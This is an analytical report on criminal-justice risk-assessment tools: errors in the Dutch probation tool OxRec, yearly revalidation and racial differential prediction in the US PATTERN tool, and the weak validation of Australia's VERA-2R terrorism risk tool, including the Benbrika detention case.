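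### What the 21 per cent counts

The Inspectorate used a simulation to estimate the combined effect of the coding mistakes and the two missing inputs. For each case it calculated the risk twice, once with the intended formula and once as the probation service's software did.

| Risk category | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
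| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The risk category was wrong in about 21 per cent of cases for general reoffending and 6 per cent for violent reoffending. The predicted percentage for general reoffending was too low in three-quarters of the cases, by an average of 4.9 points. Where it was too high, the average error was 6.2 points. The simulation used the developers' recalibrated formula as the correct one, so it did not include the effect of the changed definitions or the outdated Swedish weights.

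However, these cases are hypothetical. According to the report's Appendix B, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million, and counted each one once, however rare or common it was. Half of the combinations therefore describe women, who made up 6 per cent of the prisoners and 12 per cent of the non-prisoners in the Dutch validation. Where severe mental illness is an input, half of the combinations include it, compared with 3 per cent of the Swedish prisoners.

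This could even reverse the finding that most of the wrong scores were too low. The swap lowered scores for people detained for six months or more. Three of the four detention-length bands cover these people, so they make up much of the simulation. But the Dutch validation sample had only 1,962 of them, and 6,329 non-prisoners, whose scores the swap raised. In a similar caseload, the swap would have made about three times as many general risk scores too high as too low. The other mistakes would offset some of this, and the present caseload may be different, but the simulation does not show that Dutch probation usually underestimated risk.

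The probation service could get a better estimate by running the correct formula on the answers that officers entered for real people and counting how many risk categories change. The only missing input would be severe mental illness.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid itself gave a higher figure in a press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), which said the risk was wrong in "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The trade outlet Security Management repeated this in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, as did a member of parliament in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), published by the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The state secretary for justice replied with the figures of 21 and 6 per cent. The press release does not explain the quarter, which may be 21 per cent rounded up. It also presents the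 figure as a share of recommendations about real people, although the simulation counted combinations of inputs.

### Pressure to follow the score

Officers first assessed nine areas of a person's life, such as housing, work and friends, and could depart from OxRec's score if they gave reasons. The probation service describes the score as a mirror for the officer's own judgement.

Its training material was less neutral. A training podcast told officers that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also said that an officer who thought the risk was medium when OxRec rated it low could check whether the percentage was a point or two away from "medium" and adjust their own judgement accordingly. The software showed the OxRec result immediately before the officer entered a final rating, and copied the result into the report automatically. It did not show the weights, so an officer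 could not see which answers had produced a high score.

Of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed, some said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it left them less to think about and justify, and that it could settle doubtful cases. Others stressed that they still had to justify their rating fully and could depart from the score. In 2023 and 2024 the final rating matched OxRec 78 per cent of the time. This does not show how often the score changed an officer's mind, because many officers would have reached the same rating without it. Better evidence comes from an earlier study, in which researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that OxRec and criminal history had the most influence on officers' overall ratings, and that OxRec had the most influence on their ratings for violence. They nevertheless concluded that OxRec was not decisive for the overall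 rating.

The Inspectorate also found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate, all of them concerning general reoffending, where the errors were larger. It did not investigate whether any wrong score had changed a sentence.

### Neighbourhood and income

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. The minister responsible replied that the score measured socio-economic status, not ethnicity. This did not address the objection, since a measure of socio-economic status can still be a close proxy for ethnicity.

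The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers neighbourhood and income likely proxies for race or nationality. Its guidelines allow an agency to use such inputs only under strict conditions, which include showing that the inputs substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The Inspectorate found that the probation service had met none of these requirements and concluded that its use of the two inputs was unlawful. In the five years after Van Dijck's article, the service had not measured whether OxRec discriminated.

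OxRec's developers have defended the use of background information. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment* (Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe, 2022) lists the exclusion of important background predictors among the reasons why existing tools perform unevenly. But Fazel and two co-authors from the probation service had stated in an earlier reply to Van Dijck that the neighbourhood score changes a person's predicted risk by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The Inspectorate argued from this figure that the input probably does not improve the predictions substantially. Nobody has published a comparison of OxRec with and without the two inputs, which would help to settle the matter.

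The government has not yet decided. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), also published by the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary agreed that ignoring such factors could make risk estimates less realistic and said the probation service would remove them only if they caused unjustified discrimination.

### The tools for sexual offending

The same officers use three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Static-99R covers mostly fixed facts. STABLE-2007 scores 13 changeable factors, such as loneliness and impulsiveness, and ACUTE-2007 scores seven that can change quickly, such as access to potential victims. In 2023 and 2024, officers used Static-99R about 1,500 times a year, STABLE-2007 about 1,100 times and ACUTE-2007 about 400 times.

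The Inspectorate found no errors in how the software calculated each of these scores. But when an officer uses more than one tool, the manuals require a combined rating, which the software did not produce. Officers had to work it out themselves, starting from the Static-99R category and moving it up or down a level if another tool gave a high or low result.

There is little evidence that the tools work in the Netherlands. Researchers tested Static-99R on Dutch men from 1995 to 2002, all of them in prison or treatment institutions, and found an AUC of 0.74. They did not check calibration, so nobody knows whether Dutch men in the "high" category reoffend at the expected rate. The probation service had no evidence that anyone had validated STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 in the Netherlands.

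The labels could also mislead. On Static-99R, "high" starts at a 19.6 per cent risk of sexual reoffending, while on OxRec it starts at 30 per cent for violence and 50 per cent for any offence. For the sexual offence tools, officers saw the category and the points but not a percentage. Their final ratings agreed with these tools 82.1 per cent of the time, slightly more often than with OxRec.

### The pause and the government's reply

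The Inspectorate warned the heads of the probation organisations in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn, but officers kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. At the usual rate, they would have made about 25,000 more assessments after the warning. The state secretary told parliament that pausing earlier would not have been responsible, because many officers needed new working arrangements first.

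In its response, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) expressed regret and announced that the probation service would follow all the recommendations, including regular validation and retraining, and software checks after every change. During the pause, officers rely on their structured assessment, with measures such as review by a colleague. This need not make their advice worse, since the 2022 review of sentencing tools found no difference in accuracy between structured professional judgement and actuarial instruments. The three tools for sexual offending stay in use.

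The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid intends to bring OxRec back once the service has made the improvements, and promised parliament an update in autumn 2026. It argues that nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice, because an officer's judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards. In an internal memo, *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), the ministry acknowledges that probation advice influences decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. When a member of parliament asked whether anyone had demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of an algorithm, the state secretary answered no. This is weak reassurance, because if nobody can trace the effect of a wrong score, as the ministry argues, no such case could come to light.

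### Whether OxRec counts as AI

The probation service and the Inspectorate also disagree about whether OxRec is an AI system under the EU's AI Act. If it is, it counts as high-risk, and by the Inspectorate's reading the service must meet most of the duties for such systems by August 2030. The Act bans systems that predict crime solely by profiling people, but the Inspectorate thinks the ban doesn't cover OxRec because an officer makes the final assessment. That argument is weaker if officers simply adopt the score.

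The service argued that OxRec is not AI because it does not keep learning while in use. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening* (Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, 2026) agrees with the Inspectorate that this argument fails. Under the Act, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptation is optional, and most machine-learning systems in use do not adapt either.

The Act does require that a system can "infer" how to produce its output, and whether OxRec can is harder to settle. The Inspectorate says it can, because Cox regression learned the weights from data on 37,100 prisoners whose later offending was known. Bijlsma and colleagues find this argument plausible but not conclusive. In Cox regression, people decide in advance which inputs to include and how they combine, and the algorithm estimates only the weights. A neural network can also find combinations that nobody specified, for instance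 that young people with many convictions form a separate risk group. But computer scientists routinely describe equally simple methods, such as those in spam filters, as machine learning. The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading, although they are not binding.

The Inspectorate decided that Static-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. Bijlsma and colleagues find this distinction unconvincing. The exception for rules written by people seems meant for software that sorts or filters a database, and these three tools also rest on statistical research.

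A broad reading of "infer" could bring much ordinary statistics in schools, banks and hospitals under the Act, while a narrow one could exclude scores that affect whether a person goes to prison. The definition also requires a machine, so a risk tool that an officer fills in on paper would fall outside it even if its questions and weights were identical to those of a software version. The EU's Court of Justice will have to decide how broadly to read "infer".

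## PATTERN in US federal prisons and what yearly revalidation achieves

Dutch probation used OxRec for more than seven years without regularly revalidating it. By contrast, the First Step Act of December 2018 ordered the US attorney general to create a risk tool for all federal prisoners and to "review, validate, and release publicly" the system every year. Each review must include a statistical validation. It must also compare reoffending rates among prisoners in the same risk category, to find unwarranted disparities between demographic groups.

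The Federal Bureau of Prisons began scoring prisoners with the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) in January 2020.

### How PATTERN works

PATTERN has four scales, which cover general and violent reoffending separately for men and women. Its developers built them from records of about 150,000 people released between 2009 and 2013. They used boosted regression, a machine-learning method, to select the items and their weights. General reoffending means a return to federal custody or any rearrest within three years, excluding traffic offences other than drunk driving. Violent reoffending means a rearrest for an act of violence. Both outcomes therefore share the weaknesses of arrest as a proxy for crime.

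The scales use 15 items. On the men's general scale, criminal history can add up to 40 points and youth can add up to 35 points. Past violence, escapes and misconduct in prison add smaller amounts, while education, drug treatment, courses and prison work take points off.

A hypothetical man of 29 (28 points) has a moderate criminal record (16), a school diploma (−2), an untreated drug problem (0) and one minor disciplinary report from over a year ago (1). He scores 43, which is "medium". Completing two courses would lower his score to 37, which is "low". Turning 30 would also move him to "low", because it takes off seven points.

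A prisoner's overall category is the higher of the two results. Prisoners whose offences do not disqualify them earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days of approved programmes. Those in the minimum and low categories earn 15, provided their risk has not risen over two assessments. The credits bring forward release or a move to a halfway house or home confinement. A low-risk prisoner can therefore earn about 60 more days from a year of programmes than a medium-risk one, so the line between low and medium is the most important.

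### What the first review found

In August 2020 the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, hired Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, two consultants who had not built PATTERN. They checked the developers' data and code, and their findings appeared in January 2021 in the institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*.

Some of the errors were misprints in the published scoring rules, which the Bureau had followed. On the women's violence scale, for instance, criminal history could add 20 points instead of 10.

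Other errors were in the data used to estimate the weights. The developers had measured age and 11 other items at the date of release, although prison staff have to score them at the date of assessment. They had counted taking part in a course as completing it, and each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed programme. People who had finished both residential and non-residential drug treatment got credit only for the non-residential kind. Staff scored most of these items as the manual described, so they applied weights that the developers had estimated from items measured differently.

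Correcting the data changed 37 of the 60 weights. The consultants and the Bureau then scored everyone in custody on 28 November 2020 with both the old and the corrected weights:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| In custody | 122,891 | 7,778 |
| Changed category | 13,410 (10.9%) | 760 (9.8%) |
| Moved down to low from medium | 2,793 | 100 |
| Moved up from low to medium or high | 2,337 | 248 |

By the corrected weights, 2,893 people had been on the wrong side of the line to their own cost, and 2,585 to their advantage.

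The review first said that the Bureau would reassess all 14,170 people whose category had changed. A revised version cut the number to 1,745, because the Bureau would correct only the misprints for now. The new weights needed the attorney general's approval, and the department adopted them as version 1.3 only in April 2022.

The Institute argued that the errors had not affected anyone's credits, because the pandemic had kept prisoners from taking part in programmes. But it acknowledged that the Bureau had used PATTERN scores, among other factors, to decide who could leave for home confinement during the pandemic. *Reprogramming Recidivism* (Cyphert, 2020) calls this an unexpected use of the tool. The review did not estimate how many people a wrong score had kept in prison.

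The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the Bureau's researchers later compared the risk levels staff had calculated by hand with a computer's results for the same prisoners. More than 20 per cent differed, about twice the share affected by the wrong weights. Staff had saved only the final category, so the researchers had to search paper files for the causes. Mistakes were most common on complicated items, such as disciplinary reports and courses. The Bureau automated the scoring in August 2021.

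### Accuracy after the correction

The first review postponed the statistical validation until the tool was fixed. The next three tested version 1.3 on people released in later fiscal years, which start in October:

| Published | People tested | AUC at last assessment |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | None | None |
| December 2021 | Released 2014 to 2017 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| March 2023 | Released 2018 | 0.76 to 0.78 |
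| August 2024 | Released 2019 | 0.75 to 0.78 |

These figures are better than those of most sentencing tools. But the developers had reported 0.77 to 0.79 for the faulty version, so AUCs alone would not have revealed the error. The figures also describe each person's last assessment before release. At the first assessment, the AUCs in the December 2021 review were 0.71 to 0.76, and prisoners can earn credits long before their last assessment.

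PATTERN's risk categories do separate people by how likely they are to reoffend. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), 10 per cent of minimum-risk men released in 2019 reoffended within three years, compared with 31 per cent of low-risk, 59 per cent of medium-risk and 78 per cent of high-risk men.

PATTERN predicts violence less well. Its violence scale gave a medium or high rating to 78 per cent of the men whom police later arrested for violence, but also to 38 per cent of the other men. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, and only 32 per cent of the men with those ratings were rearrested for violence. Such a rating is easier to defend as a reason to withhold five days of credit a month than as a reason to detain someone, although the lost days add up over a long sentence.

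The Act also requires PATTERN to use indicators that can change in prison. Men's general scores fell by 7.5 points on average between the first and last assessments, and ageing accounted for about a third of the fall. Among people with the same first score, those whose scores fell further reoffended less. The December 2021 review infers that "reducing one's risk level may lower one's likelihood for recidivism", but this does not follow, because prisoners who finish courses may have been more determined to stay out of trouble from the start.

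### Testing whether a score means the same for every group

The January 2021 review said that PATTERN "appeared to be well-calibrated" by race, citing AUCs of 0.75 to 0.80 within each group. Those AUCs measure how well PATTERN ranks people within a group, and the same score could still correspond to different risks in different groups.

For the December 2021 review, the consultants therefore tested for differential prediction, using a method from educational testing. They fitted four logistic regressions for each scale:

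1. The first predicts reoffending from race and ethnicity alone, which shows how far the groups' recorded rates differ.
2. The second uses only the PATTERN score.
3. The third uses both. For one group compared with white people, it is log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × score + c × group, where p is the probability of reoffending and "group" is 1 for members of that group and 0 for white people.
4. The fourth adds a term for score × group, to show whether the gap changes as scores rise.

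The main result is c. If c is zero, a given score means the same risk in both groups. If c is negative, members of the group reoffend less often than white people with the same score, so the scale overpredicts their risk relative to white people. If c is positive, the scale underpredicts their risk relative to white people.

For Black men released in 2019, c corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.71. If half of the white men with a certain score reoffended, the model would predict that about 42 per cent of Black men with that score would too. If 10 per cent of the white men reoffended, it would predict about 7 per cent of the Black men would. The consultants averaged such differences over the whole sample and got 6.6 percentage points.

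On the women's general scale, Black and Hispanic women released in 2014 and 2015 were on average about 6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same scores. The gap was about 10 points at the cutoff between low and medium risk, so the average understates the gap where a small difference in score can change a woman's risk category.

The next table gives the average differences on the general scales. Minus signs mark overprediction relative to white people, and "ns" means not statistically significant.

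| Group | Released 2014–15 | 2016 | 2017 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.5 (ns) | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Hispanic men | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Asian men | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −9.3 |
| Native American men | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Black women | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic women | −5.8 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Asian women | −9.2 | −4.0 (ns) | −3.8 (ns) | −9.9 (ns) |
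| Native American women | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +11.1 |

The violence scales instead underpredicted rearrest for Black people. Among men with the same score, the violent rearrest rate was 4 to 5 percentage points higher for Black men than for white men in all four samples. Among women, the gap was 1 to 2 points in three of the four. The men's violence scale also underpredicted for Native American men, but the difference was significant only in the oldest sample, where it was 1.7 points.

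Missing records may explain part of the large gap for Native Americans. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly did not have to send arrest information to the national system, so some people's criminal histories may look shorter than they are.

The figures for Black women are the hardest to excuse. Among women released in 2019, 27 per cent of Black women and 34 per cent of white women reoffended. Yet the general scale classified a slightly larger share of Black women than white women as medium or high risk (21 against 20 per cent).

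For Black men, the problem was almost absent in the oldest sample and grew over time. The Institute suggests that changes in arrest rates may have contributed, which would make this a case of drift. Drift cannot be the whole explanation for Black women, because the gap already existed in the data used to build the tool.

### What the department tried

The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) describes the main response. In April 2022 the attorney general raised the minimum score for medium risk on the general scale from 33 to 40 for men and from 35 to 39 for women. The change would move the hypothetical man with 37 points from medium to low risk. It let more people earn the extra credits and narrowed most of the racial gaps in who could earn them. But nobody's score changed, and the department conceded that the new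 cut-offs "will not directly correct" the differential prediction.

Comparing men released in 2017, scored with the old cut-offs, and men released in 2019, scored with the new ones, gives a rough idea of the effect. Among Black men who did not reoffend, the share whom the general scale had classed as medium or high risk fell from 50 to 41 per cent. Among white men who did not reoffend, it fell from 24 to 19 per cent. Black men who did not reoffend were therefore still about twice as likely as white men who did not reoffend to be classed as medium or high risk. The drawback of the change was that the share of all male reoffenders classed as minimum or low risk rose from 20 to 30 per cent.

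The consultants also tried reweighting the items that caused the largest gaps. This helped in some comparisons, but it could not work for five groups at once when the scale overpredicted for some and underpredicted for others. Separate scales for each group could solve that problem, but using race in this way might violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The consultants also calculated that equalizing predictions on the men's general scale would require adding more than ten points to every Native American man's score, which would make many of them lose the extra credits.

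In 2022 the department consulted eight academic experts and held two sessions with outside groups. Participants' suggestions included counting convictions instead of arrests and giving old convictions less weight. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect reconviction data. A year later, the Institute could not say when the data would be ready.

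The reviews show no general improvement. The August 2024 review says overprediction for Black men "continued to worsen", and it reports the same for Black women. The gap for Hispanic men, however, narrowed from about 6 points among those released in 2018 to 4 points a year later.

The Institute defends the tool by pointing out, correctly, that no instrument can satisfy every definition of fairness when groups reoffend at different rates. But this does not explain the failure here, because equal scores can still mean equal risk, as they roughly did with COMPAS. The Institute thought it could probably reduce differential prediction by using race or accepting some loss of accuracy. The Act requires the department to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible", which leaves the department to decide how much is possible.

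### Whether the department has kept the duty

The National Institute of Justice promised to release findings every year, but 11 months passed between the first two reviews, 15 before the third and 17 before the fourth. A January 2026 archived copy of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*, the official list of reports under the Act, shows no PATTERN review after August 2024. An entry for September 2024 concerns SPARC-13, a separate tool for assessing prisoners' needs. The attorney general's yearly reports on the Act stop at June 2024. If the list was complete, the department published no revalidation in 2025 and so broke the law's yearly schedule. It is unclear whether it published one later in 2026. In September, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new First Step Act office whose tasks include monitoring compliance with the Act, but the announcement does not mention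 revalidating PATTERN.

The next review would have been the most informative so far. Everyone in the earlier samples left prison before PATTERN came into use, so the consultants had to work out their scores from old records. The people released from October 2019 onwards include the first prisoners the Bureau had scored in prison, whose scores could have changed their release dates. The pandemic would have complicated the results, since it affected both releases and policing, but only samples that include such people can show how PATTERN performs in use.

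Yearly revalidation led outside consultants to find PATTERN's errors within a year of its introduction, by reading code and checking data definitions. OxRec's errors went unnoticed for seven years. The consultants then built version 1.3 themselves, using the original developers' method, and have been reviewing their own work since December 2021. *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) reports the tests in an academic journal, but two of its three authors are the same consultants.

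Small faults can also persist after a review has identified them. The Bureau counts prisoners on a waiting list for a high-school equivalency course as enrolled, which lowers their scores, although the developers counted them as not enrolled. The Institute reported this in March 2023 and again in August 2024.

Even a perfect risk score would not guarantee that prisoners get the credits they have earned. BOP Reform's *Following the Law Is Not Decarceration* (2026) cites a Government Accountability Office audit of 29,934 people who had enough credits to move to a halfway house or home confinement between March and December 2024. The Bureau had not applied all the credits earned by 21,190 of them, or 71 per cent.

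## VERA-2R and the attempt to score terrorist threat

PATTERN's developers had records of about 150,000 released prisoners. Nobody has comparable data on terrorism, because few people commit it and states imprison many of those who do for a long time. Australian courts can nevertheless keep people in detention after their terrorism sentences end, based on what they might do next. Government experts use VERA-2R (Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, Version 2 Revised) to support applications for this detention.

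### What the tool asks

VERA-2R is a structured professional judgement tool with 45 indicators. *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment*, a 2024 study by Belton and Cherney for the Australian Institute of Criminology, lists them all.

| Group | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, attitudes and ideology | 7 | Perceived grievance or injustice |
| Social context and intention | 7 | Target for an attack identified |
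| History, action and capacity | 6 | Paramilitary or explosives training |
| Commitment and motivation | 8 | Motivated by excitement and adventure |
| Protective factors | 6 | Family support for non-violence |
| Additional indicators | 11 | Substance use disorder |

The assessor rates each indicator in the first five groups as low, moderate or high, marks the additional ones as present or absent, and leaves blank any indicator on which there is no information. The assessor then weighs the answers and gives an overall rating of low, moderate or high, or uses a five-step scale that adds "low-moderate" and "moderate-high".

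VERA-2R's overall rating, such as "moderate," has no probability attached to it, so strictly speaking researchers cannot test its calibration as they can with a Static-99R score of 4, which comes with a predicted rate to compare with later outcomes. They can still test whether people with higher VERA-2R ratings are more dangerous than people with lower ones, and whether two assessors give the same person the same rating.

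### From a rating to "unacceptable risk"

*That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code* (Naylor, 2024) explains that the division covers adults in custody for terrorism offences that carry seven or more years in prison. A government minister can ask a state or territory Supreme Court for a continuing detention order, which keeps the person in prison, or an extended supervision order, which sets conditions for life outside.

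To order detention, the judge must be satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that the person poses an "unacceptable risk" of committing a serious terrorism offence, and that no less restrictive measure is available. To order supervision, the judge need only find it more likely than not that the person poses such a risk, but the conditions must be reasonably necessary to protect the community.

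The "high degree of probability" applies to whether the risk is unacceptable, not to whether the person will offend. A judge could be almost certain that a 5 per cent chance of an attack is unacceptable. Washington state's law on sexual offending, by contrast, requires the probability of offending to be above 50 per cent.

The judge must consider any report by a "relevant expert", usually a clinical psychologist hired by the government. The Department of Home Affairs, the only Australian licensee of VERA-2R, provides it as a framework for the report. The psychologist uses the tool's indicators to rate the person's level of risk, and the judge decides whether that level is acceptable. Neither has a table showing how often people with a given rating go on to offend.

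The tool and the law also cover different outcomes. VERA-2R is meant to assess the risk of violent extremism, but a serious terrorism offence, such as leading a terrorist organisation, can be non-violent.

### The Australian National University's test

In 2018 the department commissioned a test of VERA-2R and of Radar, a second Australian tool, which is meant to identify people at risk of radicalisation. It received the results in May 2020. Corner and Taylor, in *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, first reviewed the research behind both tools and then ran an experiment:

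1. They assembled 60 case descriptions of one to four pages each. Some described violent extremists, and others described non-violent extremists, members of non-political groups, people at risk and ordinary people used as controls.
2. They removed names, gender and any mention of a violent or terrorist act, so that assessors would not know what each person had done.
3. They recruited 30 assessors: ten students, nine professionals who had worked on extremism cases but had no training in either tool, and eleven people with training in at least one of them.
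4. Each assessor used one tool, in most cases on four descriptions, within three and a half hours.
5. They compared the ratings with what the people had in fact done, and with other assessors' ratings of the same cases.

VERA-2R had an AUC of 0.603 for violent extremism, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.457 to 0.749. The interval includes 0.5, so the tool may predict no better than chance, but it also includes values as high as those of the better sentencing tools.

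The assessors often disagreed. Corner and Taylor measured agreement on the indicators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the 13 cases they could check, alpha for VERA-2R averaged 0.242, and they consider anything below 0.67 worthless. Training made no significant difference to agreement or the accuracy of the ratings, although with so few trained assessors the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

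Radar appeared much better, with an AUC of 0.838 for its own target, radicalisation. But Corner and Taylor also tested each tool on the other's target and on violence in general:

| Outcome | VERA-2R | Radar (in-depth stage) |
|---|---|---|
| Radicalisation | 0.699 | 0.838 |
| Violent extremism | 0.603 | 0.644 |
| Violence | 0.510 | 0.546 |

The tools differed by only 0.04 on violent extremism, well within the margin of error. Much of Radar's apparent advantage therefore comes from its easier target. Its documents define that target in seven ways, and Corner and Taylor counted violent, non-violent and at-risk people as fitting it. Assessors' comments also suggest they relied on their own knowledge more than on Radar.

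Both tools were better at identifying radicals than at identifying violent people. This matters because everyone facing a Division 105A order already has a terrorism conviction, so the court has to distinguish among extremists. That is harder than distinguishing among people in a sample that includes ordinary people.

Some of the experiment's other figures are hard to use. VERA-2R's reported sensitivity is 60 per cent, its specificity 64 per cent (a false positive rate of 36 per cent) and its PPV 64 per cent. But about 29 per cent of the cases assessed with the tool were violent extremists, and at that base rate a single cut-off with this sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of only 40 per cent. The discrepancy probably arises because "moderate" ratings do not fit a yes-or-no calculation. Corner and Taylor consider the AUC the more accurate measure.

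The study was meant to have 67 assessors, but extreme weather, illness and scheduling problems left it with 30. Some cases had to be replaced because assessors recognised them. Trained assessors found the case descriptions short for use with VERA-2R, but said that real files often contain even less.

### Where "flipping a coin" came from

Giannini wrote in *Probe of Dutton overseeing terror case document failure*, a report for the Australian news agency AAP, that the study had found the tool "as effective as flipping a coin". The nearest wording in the study is that it is unreasonable to expect either tool to predict "with anything other than chance" without a strong basis for choosing the risk factors. That argument rests on the poor quality of the underlying research, not on a test result. It applies equally to Radar, which then did well on its own target.

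The experiment supports a narrower criticism of VERA-2R, that nobody had shown it could identify violent extremists better than chance. When a court is asked to imprison someone partly on the basis of the tool, this is nearly as damaging as proof that the tool is useless, because the person facing detention does not have to prove that.

Corner and Taylor's review of the evidence behind the tools was harsher than their experimental findings. The manuals' sources were mostly theoretical claims, second-hand citations and media articles. VERA-2R's developers had also consulted practitioners, who may have suggested factors that a manual could not properly cite. Corner and Taylor concluded that neither tool followed the full method of structured professional judgement (SPJ), which requires an empirical foundation, and called them "SPJ 'lite'".

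### Why 14.2 per cent is not a measure of accuracy

Corner and Taylor also searched the wider research and found more than 1,500 variables statistically linked to radicalisation or violent extremism. VERA-2R covered 14.2 per cent of them and Radar 5.9 per cent. These percentages measure coverage, though they are easy to misread as overall scores for the tools.

Coverage is a poor guide to accuracy because variables overlap. Once an assessor knows that someone's closest friends are violent extremists, ten more facts about the same friendships may add little. Some of the 1,500 links will also be chance findings from a single sample, and only social networks, being male and being younger were consistent themes across the research. Static-99R has ten items, yet it ranks men by risk with an AUC of about 0.70. In the experiment, Radar covered fewer variables than VERA-2R and had the higher AUC.

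The low figure suggests that the tools' authors did not choose the factors through a systematic review. According to Corner and Taylor, neither tool had factors that dealt directly with a person's social network, although VERA-2R covers contact with violent extremists and family and friends involved in violence.

The recommendation to add the missing variables to the tools is less convincing. OxRec's developers wanted at least ten reoffenders for each input. By that rule, a statistical model with 1,500 inputs would need data on at least 15,000 people who had gone on to commit the offence.

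### The second test

Belton and Cherney took the 50 best-documented cases, with an average of 29 sources each, from a database of people who radicalised in Australia between 1985 and 2022. They counted 37 people as violent, including some who had only made concrete plans for violence, and 13 as non-violent, such as people who had financed a terrorist organisation. After taking the department's three-day course on VERA-2R, they each rated all 50 cases separately.

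For the accuracy tests they merged "low" and "moderate". Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Violent | Non-violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Rated low or moderate | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Total | 37 | 13 | 50 |

The AUC was 0.630 (interval 0.455 to 0.805), again not significantly better than chance. Merging two of the three levels discards information, so the full scale might have done somewhat better.

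Of the 25 people rated high, 21 were violent, a positive predictive value of 84 per cent, but 74 per cent of the whole sample was violent. A high rating was given to 57 per cent of the violent people and 31 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. At that ratio, if 3 in 100 released prisoners went on to commit a violent extremist act, about 5 per cent of the people rated high would do so. Pollanen's inequality requires a ratio of about 32 at that base rate for a high rating to be right half the time.

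All 50 people were committed to an ideology that justifies violence, so that indicator could not separate the violent from the non-violent. Paramilitary or explosives training was more common among the non-violent (6 of 13) than the violent (5 of 37), because the people with training included leaders, travel organisers and people who wrote terrorist manuals. Four indicators were significantly more common among the violent: grievance, emotional reactions to perceived injustice, dehumanising the intended targets, and hostility to national identity. With 28 risk indicators to compare, chance alone would probably produce one or two such differences.

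The two researchers agreed far more often than the assessors in the earlier experiment. Their intraclass correlation on the overall rating, a different measure of agreement, was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. The different statistics may explain part of the gap. But the two researchers were also colleagues who had the same training and worked from thick files, whereas the earlier assessors had different backgrounds and worked from a few pages. The result shows that consistent ratings are possible, but not that two psychologists on opposite sides of a court case would agree. Belton and Cherney accept that a larger and more varied group of assessors might have produced a different result.

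### The Benbrika case

In 2008 a jury convicted Abdul Nacer Benbrika of three offences related to leading a terrorist organisation, and his 15-year sentence was due to end in November 2020. The government applied to keep him in prison, and the validity of the risk assessment was a key issue at the hearing. The department had held Corner and Taylor's report since May. The law required the minister to disclose material that counted against an order, but Benbrika's lawyers never received the report. On 24 December 2020 the court ordered three more years of detention.

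Benbrika then challenged the law itself, but in 2021 a majority of the High Court upheld it as protective rather than punitive. The report was still secret when four of the judges noted that the law contained safeguards, including the duty to disclose.

The study came to light through Grant Donaldson, who was then reviewing security laws as the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM). He noticed it on Corner's web page, used compulsory powers to obtain it around September 2022, and discussed it at a public hearing that November. Benbrika applied for a review of his detention the next month.

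Donaldson's review of Division 105A, published in March 2023, recommended abolishing continuing detention orders. Donaldson questioned whether anyone could ever produce validated evidence that a particular person will commit extremist violence, and argued that research on so small a group should not be a substantial part of the basis for imprisoning people. The review also noted that neither the United Kingdom nor New Zealand had a comparable scheme, although both had suffered terrorist attacks. According to Giannini, Donaldson also recommended ensuring that the government discloses reports of this kind.

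Justice Hollingworth of the Supreme Court of Victoria heard the review in June 2023. The government's expert rated Benbrika's risk "moderate-low", while his own expert called it "miniscule". Hollingworth found that he still posed an unacceptable risk of radicalising others, and he left prison that December under a supervision order. She set the order at one year instead of the three the government wanted, partly because she did not want the government to benefit from withholding the report.

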